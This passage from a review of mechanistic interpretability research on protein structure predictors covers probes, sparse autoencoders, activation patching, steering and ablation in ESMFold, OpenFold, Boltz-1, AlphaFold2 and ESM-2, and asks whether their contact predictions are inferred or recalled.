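The encoder matrix W_enc produces one number per dictionary feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as x̂, a weighted sum of the 16 corresponding rows of W_dec. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping every decoder row at length one. It also periodically restarts features that never become active, pointing them at examples the dictionary reconstructs badly.

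Dictionaries were trained at blocks 0, 12, 24, 36 and 47 of ESMFold's 48-block trunk. Those for the single representation, which has 1,024 numbers per residue, had 8,192 features and were trained on 95 million residue activations from 500,000 sequences. Those for the pair representation had 4,096 features and were trained on 4.8 million pairs from 967 proteins. With 16 active features, the single-representation dictionaries reproduced 86 to 90% of the variance, and with 128 they reproduced 97 to 99%. The interpreted version used 16, so it leaves out some of what the trunk contains.

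ESM-2's final-layer states served as the baseline for measuring what the trunk adds. One logistic regression was trained on those states alone and another on the states together with the trunk features, and the two were compared on proteins left out of both training sets. For a relation between two residues, the baseline input was the residues' two vectors and the channel-by-channel product of those vectors.

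The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For contacts, this is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen contact a higher score than a randomly chosen non-contact. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| Ladder continuation | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
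| Strand orientation | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Membership of a strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
| Ligand binding | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Burial | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The first three rows concern pairs of residues. Strands are extended stretches of chain that can lie side by side, and a ladder is a run of paired residues along two of them. Strand orientation is whether two paired strands run in the same or opposite directions. The other rows concern properties of single residues, such as whether a residue is buried inside the protein.

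The gains over ESM-2 alone show that the trunk adds information about relations between residues and almost nothing about individual residues. The raw scores are misleading because, with the trunk features included, the probe does better on active sites (0.984) than on contacts (0.954), but ESM-2 alone already reaches 0.978 on active sites. Active sites therefore have little room to improve, but burial, at 0.827, has plenty and still gains nothing.

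Adding thousands of features can change a score by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled the trunk features across examples, which keeps each feature's distribution but breaks its link to the residues. The shuffled features changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.010 in either direction. The three gains for pairs of residues are far outside that range, and the change for metal binding is barely outside it.

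The strand orientation test also has a good control for distance, a correlate of orientation. Liu and colleagues compared only strand pairs at similar distances, so the average separation in space differed by just 0.05 Å between the two orientations. Distance alone then scored 0.511, close to chance, so the probe must be using something else about the strands' arrangement.

The +0.318 gain on contacts shows that the trunk makes contacts much easier to read, but not that it computed them from scratch. The baseline probe takes only two residue vectors and their product, which may be a poor way to get contacts out of ESM-2, and other methods recover contacts from protein language models. A linear probe on dictionary features is also a nonlinear probe of the original vectors, because the encoder is nonlinear. This probably matters little here, since for distance the dictionary features gave an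 R² of 0.69 at the last block and the raw vectors gave 0.67.

A probe with a high AUROC can still flag many false contacts. In a 100-residue protein with 150 contacts and 4,800 other pairs, a probe that finds 90% of the contacts and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs can have an AUROC around 0.95. It would flag 135 real contacts and 480 false ones. Anyone who wants to know whether the encoded contact map is good enough to build a structure from should also report precision.

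Dictionary features need the same controls as probes. Liu and colleagues looked for a feature that detects N-linked glycosylation, the attachment of a sugar to the amino acid asparagine. The best feature had a raw AUROC of 0.950, but its score fell to 0.563 when they compared only residues of the same type within the same protein, because it was mostly detecting asparagine. When they selected features by the stricter score instead, they found one that reached 0.782.

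### Labels written by a language model

A dictionary of several thousand numbered features is not much easier to understand than the original activations. Liu and colleagues had a language model label 8,567 of them, 5,595 from the single representation and 2,972 from the pair representation. For a residue feature, they gave the model the residues that activated it most, with structural and functional details such as burial and number of contacts. For a pair feature, they gave it statistics on the pairs and a few examples. The model returned a short label and a category for each feature.

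The labels turn an unsorted dictionary of features into a list of hypotheses, including some that researchers would not have thought to probe for. They also let researchers count features by type. When categories that could be either geometric or non-geometric were left out, 91% of pair features had geometric labels, compared with 57% of single-representation features.

A plausible label can be wrong, so Liu and colleagues checked the labels in several ways. In one check, they withheld each feature's amino-acid purity, the share of its activity that falls on one type of residue, from the labelling model. Purity still predicted whether the model had labelled the feature as an amino-acid detector (AUROC 0.85). This is fairly weak evidence, because the examples in the prompt named the amino acids and the model could estimate purity from them.

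They also swapped the questions, in case asking about relations between residues had produced the geometric labels. The model still labeled 99% of the pair features as geometric when given the question written for single residues. The share of single-representation features labeled geometric fell from 57% to 32% with the pair question, so the wording does affect the count, but in the opposite direction from what would explain the contrast.

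The most convincing check used the labels to predict something new. Liu and colleagues grouped pair features by label and trained a probe on each group. At block 24, features with strand labels scored 0.938 at detecting paired strands and 0.839 at detecting contacts between residues four apart in a helix. Features with helix labels scored 0.737 on the strand task and 0.989 on the helix task. Random groups of the same size scored about 0.67 on both. Because the model had written the labels before these tests, the results show that the labels carry information about the geometry each group encodes. They support the labels as groups but don't guarantee that any single label is correct.

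### A procedure for any module and any quantity

1. **Fix the target.** Define the quantity exactly, for example beta carbons within 8 Å, and take the correct values from experiment. Use the model's own output only to study when it settles on an answer.
2. **Choose the cases.** Include inputs on which the whole system fails. Keep whole protein families, or the equivalent groups in another field, in either the training or the test data.
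3. **Build a baseline from the module's input.** Give it every simple clue available, then add the module's activations and report the gain.
4. **Test the probe's own ability.** Repeat the measurement with shuffled activations, with random labels tied to the input, and with an untrained copy of the module.
5. **Hold correlates fixed.** Score the probe among cases that share the same separation, residue type or other likely shortcut.
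6. **Vary the probe.** Start with a linear one. If a stronger probe does better, check that its advantage survives the controls. If both fail, let the probe read more of the module before concluding that the information is absent.
7. **Intervene.** Change the activations along the direction the probe found and measure whether the system's output changes as the decoded quantity says it should.

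## Changing the representation and watching the predicted structure

A probe can find accurate distances in the pair representation even if the structure module doesn't use them, because the distance loss trains the representation to encode them. To test whether the structure module uses them, researchers have to change the encoded distances, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the predicted structure changes.

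Researchers intervene on folding trunks in four main ways. Activation patching overwrites part of the model's internal state with the state from a run on another protein. Steering adds a chosen direction to the state, scaling multiplies the state by a number, and ablation switches off a component. Most of the evidence comes from *Two Stages of Folding*, a set of experiments on ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1.

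### Patching a hairpin into a helical protein

The patching experiments exchange two common shapes, the beta hairpin and the helix-turn-helix. A beta hairpin is a pair of neighbouring strands that run in opposite directions, joined by a tight loop. A helix-turn-helix is a pair of helices joined by a short turn. Residues on facing strands of a hairpin are in contact, so turning a helix-turn-helix into a hairpin requires a new set of contacts.

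Each trial uses a donor protein with a hairpin and a target protein with a helix-turn-helix. The researchers run the donor through the trunk and save its pair representation and its sequence representation, which has one vector per residue. They then run the target and, at chosen blocks, overwrite its values for a stretch of 15 to 20 residues with the donor's values, lining up the two loops. The run continues normally to the final structure. A program called DSSP labels each residue of the structure as helix, strand or neither, which shows whether the stretch has become a hairpin.

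*Two Stages of Folding* reports about 10,000 trials on 100 helical and 100 hairpin targets, with recycling off. The hairpin targets tested the reverse change, from hairpin to helices. Patching both representations at all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40% of trials. The test for success is lenient, because two strands of two residues each can count as a hairpin and the new shape need not match the donor's exact geometry.

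Patching other parts of ESMFold worked much less well. Overwriting the states of its language model, ESM-2, or the outputs of the structure module's attention steps rarely produced a hairpin. Even replacing the target's amino acids with the donor's before the run produced hairpins less often than patching the trunk. One possible reason is that the donor's trunk states also reflect the rest of the donor protein, and swapping the amino acids doesn't transfer that information.

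### Early and late blocks

To find out when each representation matters, the researchers patched one representation at one block. They used only the roughly 4,000 donor–target pairs for which patching everything had worked. Sequence patches succeeded about 40% of the time at block 0 and rarely after block 7. In ESMFold and OpenFold, pair patches began to work around block 25 and succeeded most often near block 35, at a rate of about 22% in ESMFold. As shares of all the original trials, these peaks are only about 16% for sequence patches and 9% for pair patches.

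Sequence patches probably stop working because the trunk has already copied the relevant information into the pair representation. The researchers tested this by measuring how far a sequence patch moved the target's pair representation z towards the donor's:

α = ⟨z_patched − z_target, z_donor − z_target⟩ / ‖z_donor − z_target‖².

An α of 0 means that z has not moved, and an α of 1 means that it has moved all the way along the line from target to donor. After a sequence patch at block 0, α rose quickly for about ten blocks and then changed slowly. When the researchers froze the pathway that writes sequence information into the pair representation, α did not rise. Patching the pair representation at block 0 had no lasting effect, because later blocks moved it back towards the target's normal values.

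They also switched off the sequence-to-pair pathway for 15 blocks at a time after a sequence patch at block 0. Hairpins almost disappeared when the 15 blocks started early in the trunk, but success recovered fully when they started after block 12. Switching off the opposite pathway, from pair to sequence, had little effect, so the loss of hairpins was not just a general effect of cutting a connection between the two representations.

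Boltz-1 provides a further check because it writes sequence information into the pair representation only in its first four blocks. If such writes erase early pair patches in the other models, early pair patches should survive in Boltz-1. They do, and pair patches work across nearly its whole trunk.

The basic pair patch covers only pairs with both residues inside the stretch, so later blocks still have to reconcile the new hairpin with the residues around it. When the researchers also patched pairs with one residue inside the stretch and one outside, the patches worked right up to the last block. By then the trunk has almost no computation left, so the structure module must be using something in the pair vectors. But a patch replaces all 128 numbers in a vector, so this result does not show that the structure module uses the encoded distance in particular.

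### Steering the encoded distance

Steering can change the encoded distance and little else. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the distance between alpha carbons from the pair vectors of 400 proteins and tested them on 200 others. In the late blocks of all three models, R² was about 0.9. Each probe has the form

d̂_ij = w · z_ij + b,

so subtracting a multiple of w from a pair vector lowers the distance that the probe decodes.

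The researchers took helix-turn-helix regions and listed the residue pairs that would face each other if the region were a hairpin. They chose a target distance of 5.5 Å, which is typical for such pairs. For each pair they replaced the vector by

z′_ij = z_ij − αŵ,

where ŵ is w rescaled to length one. They did the same for (j, i) and repeated the change over ten consecutive blocks. Hairpins formed in all three models, most often when the researchers steered middle-to-late blocks. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, an earlier version of the work, found that steering worked best in blocks 20 to 35. At the peak, hydrogen bonds formed between the strands in about 40% of cases.

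These results are good evidence that the models use the direction that encodes distance, but weaker evidence that they use the exact distances, because the steering was very strong. The researchers set α to 20σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the pair vectors along ŵ, so each step lowers the decoded distance by 20 times the standard deviation of all decoded distances. If that standard deviation is 10 Å, a single step lowers the decoded distance by 200 Å, which puts it far below zero when the target is 5.5 Å. The network may shrink such extreme values before using them, but the experiment still shows only that a very strong signal for "close" brings residues together.

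A stricter test would set the decoded distance between the same two residues to 6, 9 and 12 Å in turn and check whether the distance in the predicted structure changes to match. Lu and colleagues did steer in the opposite direction, pushing facing residues apart, and this broke the hydrogen bonds of existing hairpins. They ran this only as a demonstration, not across the full set of proteins.

### Steering charge

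The trunk's early blocks work largely on the sequence representation. In that representation, the researchers tested charge instead of distance. Facing residues in a hairpin often carry opposite charges, which attract each other and stabilise the shape. If the models use this attraction, changing the encoded charges should change which residues end up in contact.

To find the direction that encodes charge, the researchers averaged the sequence vectors of the positively charged amino acids (lysine, arginine and histidine) and subtracted the average for the negatively charged ones (aspartate and glutamate). They computed these averages from 200 purely helical proteins so that the direction would not pick up the distances typical of hairpins. They then added the direction to every residue of one helix in a target and subtracted it from every residue of the other, with a strength of 3σ. They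 tested about 500 cases per model, and the change produced hairpins in all three models, mainly when they applied it to early blocks.

Random damage to the sequence vectors might also change the structure, so they ran two controls on ESMFold and extended one of them to the other models:

- **Like and opposite charges.** Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 Å further apart. Giving the two helices of a helical target opposite charges moved them closer together.
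- **Gradual increases.** In proteins of at most 40 residues, the distance barely changed until the steering reached about 0.4 standard deviations, then changed smoothly and levelled off. All three models showed this pattern, with the largest changes in OpenFold and the smallest in Boltz-1.

The gradual response makes it unlikely that steering breaks the prediction past some threshold. The comparison of charges is less convincing because the two conditions started from different shapes. The strands of a hairpin already touch, so almost any disturbance would move them apart. Applying both charge patterns to the same proteins would rule out this explanation. Very strong steering also made proteins collapse, and Lu and colleagues say this could be due either to the attraction or to internal states unlike any the model normally produces.

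### From pair vectors to coordinates

The pair representation can affect the final structure in two ways. It enters the structure module directly, and it also biases the attention between residues in the sequence representation inside the trunk.

In ordinary runs, these biases largely follow the contact map. *Two Stages of Folding* reports that in late blocks they separate contacts (alpha carbons within 8 Å) from other pairs with an AUROC near 1 in ESMFold and about 0.9 in OpenFold and Boltz-1. When Lu and colleagues patched a hairpin's pair vectors into ESMFold at block 27, attention rose by up to 400% between residues in contact only in the donor and fell between residues in contact only in the target. The trunk therefore uses the contacts it encodes. But switching off the biases after a patch only slightly reduced the number of hairpins, so most of the patch's effect must reach the coordinates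 in other ways.

To test the direct route, the researchers scaled every pair vector by a number c between 0 and 2 just before the structure module, left the sequence representation unchanged, and measured the average distance between alpha carbons in the output. Across 600 proteins, larger values of c gave larger structures. From c = 0 to c = 2, the average distance increased by about 15 Å in ESMFold, 20 Å in OpenFold and 13 Å in Boltz-1. In Boltz-1, most of the increase came below c = 1. Scaling the sequence representation had almost no effect.

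This fits a linear code for distance, but only loosely. If a probe decodes d̂ from the original vector, it decodes

c · w · z + b = c · d̂ + (1 − c) · b

from the scaled one. Doubling the vector gives 2d̂ − b, so pairs decoded as further apart than b would move apart, and pairs decoded as closer than b would move together. A larger average distance is what one would expect if most pairs are further apart than b. Scaling also changes every other feature in the vectors, so the test shows that the pair representation controls the size of the structure without showing that the structure module uses each distance separately.

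Scaling the sequence representation may have had no effect on the predicted structure because of layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), a commentary by AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper before publication, notes that AlphaFold2 uses this operation liberally. If it follows the point where the researchers scaled the sequence vectors, it would cancel the change no matter how much the structure module relied on them.

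### Moving pair vectors between models

If each model encoded distance in its own way, findings about OpenFold would be weak evidence about ESMFold. The researchers tested whether the encodings differ by mapping one model's pair vectors into the other's representation. They took both models' vectors for the same residue pairs, removed the correlations between channels and the differences in their scale, and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets. This procedure uses no information about the proteins' structures.

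From the middle blocks onwards, the translated vectors closely matched ESMFold's own. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled which residue pairs corresponded. They then patched translated hairpin vectors into helical proteins in ESMFold, one block at a time.

| Source of the hairpin's pair vectors | Match with ESMFold's vectors (R²) | Peak success of patching |
|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | — | 22% |
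| OpenFold | 0.90 | 15% |
| Boltz-1 | 0.75 | 10% |

OpenFold's vectors were thus about two thirds as effective as ESMFold's own, and Boltz-1's about half as effective. Translated patches, like ESMFold's own, worked only in late blocks. This held for all six combinations of source and receiving model, although the success rate depended on the direction of transfer. For example, patches from ESMFold into OpenFold had a peak success rate of about 11%.

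The patching results show that the receiving model can use at least some of what the translated vectors contain. A match between vectors would not show this on its own, because it could come from features that neither model uses. The models therefore represent local structure in largely the same way, up to a linear translation, even though ESMFold works without an alignment and the other two use one. This similarity makes it more reasonable to apply findings about one trunk to another, including AlphaFold2's Evoformer, which OpenFold reproduces.

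Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that their contacts are correct, because all three learned largely from the same public archive of experimental structures and could share its biases. If they do, a wrong contact could transfer between models as easily as a correct one.

### Skipping parts of the Evoformer

Ablation tests whether a prediction needs a component. Each operation in an Evoformer block computes an update and adds it to the existing representation, so Khire and colleagues could switch off an operation in OpenFold by leaving out its update. They ran the rest of the model normally and compared the final structure with the experimental one.

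They tested three components: the feed-forward network that ends the pair half of each block (the Pair Transition), its counterpart for the alignment (the MSA Transition), and all the triangle operations together. In the forward series, they skipped the component in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all 48 layers. In the reverse series, they started from layer 47 and worked backwards.

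In the forward series for the Pair Transition, the average TM-score fell by about 0.7 as the skipped range grew from the first 10 layers to the first 20. Since a TM-score cannot exceed 1, the average must have ended at about 0.3 or lower, so most of the predicted structures no longer had the right fold. For the triangle operations, the average dropped suddenly at around layer 30. In the reverse series, removing the MSA Transition lowered the score most in the middle layers, where the distances decoded by probes hardly improve.

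Khire and colleagues propose that the Evoformer repeatedly "matches and corrects", with operations on the alignment gathering evolutionary evidence and operations on the pair representation then making the distances more consistent. The order of the drops fits this hypothesis, but the design makes it hard to attribute a drop to particular layers, because OpenFold may tolerate losing ten Pair Transition updates but not twenty, whichever layers they come from. Skipping a fixed number of layers at different depths, as *Two Stages of Folding* did for the pathways, would separate the effect of the layers' position from the effect of how many are skipped.

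They also ran each ablation only once per protein, using the same well-predicted proteins as in their probing experiments. Recycling might have repaired some of the damage, but they left it out, as they had in the probing experiments.

### AlphaFold2's own ablations

Jumper and colleagues instead trained versions of AlphaFold2 without particular components, so each version could learn to compensate for what it lacked. Their results therefore show which components a network needs to become accurate, whereas skipping a component in a trained network shows what that network depends on. They compared each version with the average of three complete networks, using 87 protein domains from CASP14 and 2,261 newer protein chains with few close relatives of known structure.

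"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" reports that many different mechanisms contribute to AlphaFold2's accuracy. The result most relevant to the Evoformer is that networks with only triangle attention or only the triangle multiplicative update still produced highly accurate structures, although having both was better. So neither operation is indispensable, even though Khire and colleagues found that removing both from enough layers of a trained network ruins its predictions.

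A related test shows that removing one thing at a time can be misleading. Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold2 on the CASP14 proteins without some of the databases that supply related sequences, and measured the drop in GDT, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Database removed | Loss in average GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| Both | 6.1 |

The two separate losses add up to 1.1 points, less than a fifth of the loss from removing both. Each database can largely replace the other, so someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. These losses are also averages. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell or rose by more than 20 points. Components of the Evoformer could likewise replace each other or matter for only a few proteins, so a small average loss after an ablation does not show that the network normally ignores the component.

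One of AlphaFold2's ablations seems to contradict the view that the structure module depends on encoded distances. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi discusses a version without invariant point attention, the step through which the structure module receives the pair representation. This version must produce coordinates from the single representation alone, yet it is nearly as accurate as the full system if it keeps recycling. Removing recycling too lowers accuracy considerably, especially for proteins with few related sequences.

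The pair representation can still influence such a network, because the trunk passes information from it to the single representation. But a network can evidently be accurate without a structure module that uses the encoded distances directly. This is consistent with the patching and steering results, which come from networks that trained with the direct route and could learn to rely on it. We therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy alone which route it uses.

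AlQuraishi writes that removing only recycling hardly affects AlphaFold2. A reader of his post objected that the published plot shows a large drop in lDDT, and Jumper and colleagues say that recycling markedly improves accuracy.

### How well the controls answer the objections

An intervention can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose one channel of the pair vectors stays near zero for every real protein, but the coordinates change whenever someone alters it. A steering direction that included this channel would change the structure even though the channel plays no part in ordinary predictions. Distance steering risks this because it pushes the vectors far from their usual values. Patching carries less risk because the inserted vectors come from a run on a real protein, although combining them with the target's surroundings is artificial.

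In undisturbed runs, the updates from the sequence representation to the pair representation are largest in the first ten blocks, and the influence in the other direction grows in the late blocks. The interventions in *Two Stages of Folding* have their effects at the same stages, which suggests that they act through pathways the models normally use. To test whether the structure module uses the encoded distance, one could remove only the variation along the probe's direction from an ordinary run. If the predicted structure stayed the same, the structure module would have to get its distances from somewhere else.

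The altered structures are also often unrealistic. They have low pLDDT, and some contain overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain. Inverse folding, which searches for a sequence that would fold into a given shape, failed to recover sequences for them. This matters less if the question is only whether the structure module responds to the pair vectors. Low confidence is also expected when one part of the model's state describes a helix and another describes a hairpin. But the models may process such conflicting states differently from those of ordinary proteins, and none of the controls rules this out.

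One objection to ablation is that removing any part of a complicated system may break it. The pathway ablations in *Two Stages of Folding* address this fairly well, because removing the opposite pathway did little harm and removing the same pathway later did none. Khire and colleagues address it less well. Removing different components did damage at different depths, which suggests some specificity, but a low TM-score doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. They could decode distances from the runs with components removed and check whether the wrong structures contain the same wrong distances. A match would link the failure to the encoded distances more closely than the TM-score can.

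The patched regions are small, and no control addresses this. Each spans only 15 to 20 residues, so any two residues within it are fewer than 20 positions apart, and no contact between them counts as long-range. The experiments provide little evidence about the long-range contacts that determine a protein's overall fold, and *Two Stages of Folding* acknowledges that those contacts might depend on different mechanisms. The natural next experiment is to patch or steer the pair vectors that link two distant parts of a chain, such as the 12th and 90th residues, and see whether those parts come together.

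## Whether the encoded contacts are inferred or recalled

The pair vector for residues 12 and 90 may indicate a contact because the network inferred it from the way their columns in the alignment vary together. Alternatively, the network may have recalled it from similar proteins in its training data, in which the corresponding residues touch. Both routes usually give the same answer for a protein with relatives in the training data, and the probing and patching experiments were not designed to distinguish them. The answers differ when a protein has no relatives in the training data, or when those relatives fold differently. Only a network that infers contacts should still find them in these cases, provided the alignment contains the evidence.

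A network could store whole folds or smaller pieces, such as two short stretches of sequence that usually pack against each other. It could combine stored pieces into a fold that was absent from its training data, so correct predictions of new folds rule out only recall of whole folds.

### Recognised folds or a learned energy

Skolnick and colleagues attribute AlphaFold2's accuracy to its ability to recognize known folds. Roney and Ovchinnikov propose instead that the network has learned an energy function, which scores how stable a sequence would be in a given shape. Proteins tend to settle into shapes with low free energy, so a network with an accurate energy function could score shapes even for sequences unlike those in its training data.

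Outeiral and colleagues found that structure predictors do not reproduce protein folding pathways. This is only weak evidence against a learned energy function, because a function can identify the correct final structure without describing the pathway to it. There is also evidence for such a function. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, cites work by Chang and Perez, who ran AlphaFold2 without alignments or templates and obtained intermediate structures consistent with folding experiments.

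The Evoformer could also infer contacts from correlated mutations, much as a Potts model does without storing any folds or computing any physical energy. This is the oldest explanation, and it is separate from both recognition and energy. AlphaFold2 relies on its alignment, since it is far less accurate without one, but that doesn't show that it uses correlated mutations. An alignment also shows which residues a family conserves, which could help the network recognise the family.

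### Contacts in attention maps

Protein language models are a useful comparison because they train only on sequences, by filling in hidden residues. They therefore cannot memorise structures, and any contacts they encode must come from sequence statistics.

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, examined the attention heads of five such models. Each head computes its own set of attention weights between residues. For each head, they counted how many of the residue pairs with a weight above 0.3 were contacts, defined as residues within 8 Å of each other but at least six positions apart in the chain. In the best head of the largest model, 63.2% of these pairs were contacts, compared with 1.3% of all pairs in the data. Because the best of that model's 480 heads could score well by chance, they corrected for the number of heads and compared the results with shuffled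 attention weights. They describe the analysis as purely associative, since they did not test whether the models use these heads.

In *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues turned this correlation into a contact predictor. They fitted a logistic regression to the attention maps of ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2, using the known structures of 20 proteins, and tested it on 14,842 others. They used Gremlin, a program that fits a Potts model to each protein's alignment, as the baseline.

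| Method | Long-range precision at L |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, sequences from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 1 protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% |

The regression is a probe, but one protein is far too little data for it to learn what contacts look like in thousands of others, so it must mostly be locating information that ESM-1b already had. ESM-1b also clearly outperformed Gremlin on proteins with few known relatives. Gremlin is fitted separately to each protein family, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them and can apply what it learned from one family to another. It could be transferring physical knowledge or stored fragments, and attention maps alone don't show which.

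### Isoforms predicted as fragments

A recurring error helped to distinguish these possibilities. Cells can splice the RNA from one gene in different ways, producing protein variants called isoforms. Some isoforms lack a piece of a compact domain, and in many cases the rest of the domain probably cannot hold the original shape. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) predicted the structures of 18 such isoforms with AlphaFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold, another predictor built on a language model.

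One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices. AlphaFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold all predicted that the rest would keep nearly the same shape as in the complete protein, with typical deviations of 0.49 Å, 0.81 Å and 1.01 Å respectively. The predicted structures have a cleft where the missing helices would sit, lined with hydrophobic residues, which normally avoid water. Predictions for many of the other isoforms showed the same pattern, often with high confidence. A public database of AlphaFold2 predictions includes a myoglobin isoform with a confidence score (pLDDT) of 94.3 out of 100.

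A system that had learned the physics of folding should at least have assigned lower confidence to these shapes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge having no experimental structures of the isoforms, so the error is very plausible but unconfirmed. The error is also poor evidence that AlphaFold2 recalls contacts. Most relatives in an isoform's alignment are presumably complete proteins, and their correlated mutations support the complete protein's contacts. A network that inferred contacts perfectly from this alignment, with no knowledge of physics, would make the same mistake.

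### Couplings inside ESM-2

ESM-2 receives no alignment, so any knowledge it has of correlated mutations must be in its parameters. Zhang and colleagues devised a way to extract it without training a probe, which they call the categorical Jacobian. They change each residue of a sequence to each of the 20 amino acids in turn and record how the model's scores for every amino acid at every position respond:

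J(i, a; j, b) = f(X with residue i set to a)_{j,b} − f(X)_{j,b}.

Here X is the original sequence and f(X)_{j,b} is the model's score, before conversion to a probability, for amino acid b at position j. A protein of 100 residues requires 2,000 altered sequences. For each pair of positions, the method then combines the 400 values into one number,

c_ij = √( Σ_a Σ_b J(i, a; j, b)² ),

and subtracts a background estimated from the averages for the two positions. Pairs with high scores are the predicted contacts. Applied to a Potts model, the same procedure returns the model's own coupling terms, so the two kinds of model are directly comparable.

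The test covered 1,431 proteins. Two residues counted as in contact if the carbon atoms chosen to represent them were less than 10 Å apart, a looser cutoff than usual. Of the L/2 long-range pairs with the highest-scoring ESM-2 couplings, where L is the protein's length, 80% were contacts, compared with 67% for a linear model fitted to each protein's alignment. ESM-2's contact head, a readout trained on known structures, reached 87%. The ESM-2 couplings also correlated with those from the linear model, and the correlation grew with the size of the language model before levelling off. ESM-2 therefore seems to store much the same statistics that older methods computed separately from each alignment.

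### Whole folds or pairs of motifs

ESM-2 might organise its stored statistics by family, recognising the whole protein and retrieving its contacts, or by pairs of short motifs, independently of the rest of the protein. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these hypotheses by hiding most of the sequence.

They chose two segments of 11 residues that ESM-2 predicts to be in contact, masked everything else, and then revealed more of the sequence bit by bit. In one condition, they revealed the residues next to the segments, on their outer sides. In another, they revealed the same number of residues at random places. If ESM-2 needed to identify the whole protein, scattered residues should be about as useful as neighbouring ones. To measure how much of the original prediction returned, they used

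recovery = Σ a_ij b_ij / Σ a_ij²,

where a_ij is the contact probability from the complete sequence and b_ij the probability from the masked one. They counted a contact as recovered above 0.5.

Neighbouring residues were about three times as effective as random ones when the segments' centres were 15 positions apart, and about 2.5 times as effective for more distant segments. Half of the closer pairs recovered with 16 neighbours revealed on each side. Recovering half took 22 neighbours for pairs 50 to 100 positions apart and 30 for pairs further apart. Recovery was often abrupt. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, the contact between helices centred on residues 225 and 421 was missing with 13 neighbours on each side and fully present with 14. Of the most distant pairs that recovered, 64% gained more than 0.5 from a single extra residue.

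Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 predicts contacts by looking up pairs of motifs. The model's size makes this plausible. Storing a coupling for every pair of positions in 20,000 families, with an average length of 256, would take

20,000 × (256 × 255 / 2) × 20² ≈ 261 billion parameters.

If each position has only about four contacts worth storing, the total is about 4 billion. ESM-2's improvement tapers off at roughly 3 billion parameters. These estimates are rough because they assume that each parameter stores one number. Zhang and colleagues also concede that a continuous stretch of sequence might help the model match a complete protein, and that their experiment doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the model has stored folds.

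### Which features the contacts need

The abrupt recoveries allow a causal test, because two almost identical inputs produce very different contact maps. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used two enzymes in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, an August 2025 preprint. Revealing two more residues of MetXA raised recovery from 0.02 to 0.58, and revealing four more residues of TOP2 raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

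They used sparse autoencoders to break ESM-2's activations at eight layers into features. In the run that predicted the contact, they replaced one feature at one position with its value from the run that failed, and measured the loss of recovery. They then looked for the smallest set of feature–position combinations that preserved 70% of the recovery when all others took their values from the failed run. This set contained 0.022% of the combinations for MetXA and 0.015% for TOP2.

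The two inputs differ by only a few residues, so many features presumably have similar values in both runs, and it hardly matters which of the two values they take. This makes the tiny percentages less surprising. The small set of features accounts for the difference between success and failure, but contact prediction requires more than that set.

What the features respond to is more informative. In layer 4, many respond to short motifs, such as a position two places before an isoleucine. In layers 8 to 16, some respond to particular protein domains and families. Switching off paths between the two groups showed that the domain features depend on the motif features. On a large set of other proteins, 18 of 23 proposed domain features identified their domain with an AUROC of at least 0.95. So the last residue revealed may complete a short motif, which lets ESM-2 recognise a family.

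This revives part of the hypothesis that Zhang and colleagues had rejected, since recognising a family is a step towards retrieving its fold. But the features involved are not always those of the protein's own family. In layer 8, switching off features for MetXA's own domain removed about 10% of the recovery to be explained by the layer's features, while switching off features for other domains removed 38%. ESM-2 evidently uses information that several families share.

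Two proteins chosen for their abrupt behaviour can't establish a general mechanism. The autoencoders also fail to capture much of the model's activations. For TOP2 at layer 8, the part they could not reconstruct was almost enough by itself to preserve the required recovery. Results from ESM-2 also don't automatically transfer to the Evoformer, which can read correlated mutations from an alignment instead of storing them.

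### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins test AlphaFold2 more directly. Each has two stable structures with different contacts in part of the chain. For example, the C-terminal domain of RfaH, a bacterial protein that regulates gene expression, changes from a bundle of helices to a set of strands. Lee and Porter (2026) estimate in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that perhaps 4 to 5% of proteins switch folds.

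*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction methods on 92 fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold2 had probably seen both structures of each protein during training. A method succeeded on a protein only if it produced both folds, judged by the TM-score of the switching region alone.

| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
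|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold2-multimer, for complexes | 12 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks alignment columns | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups | 18 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| All methods together | 32 |

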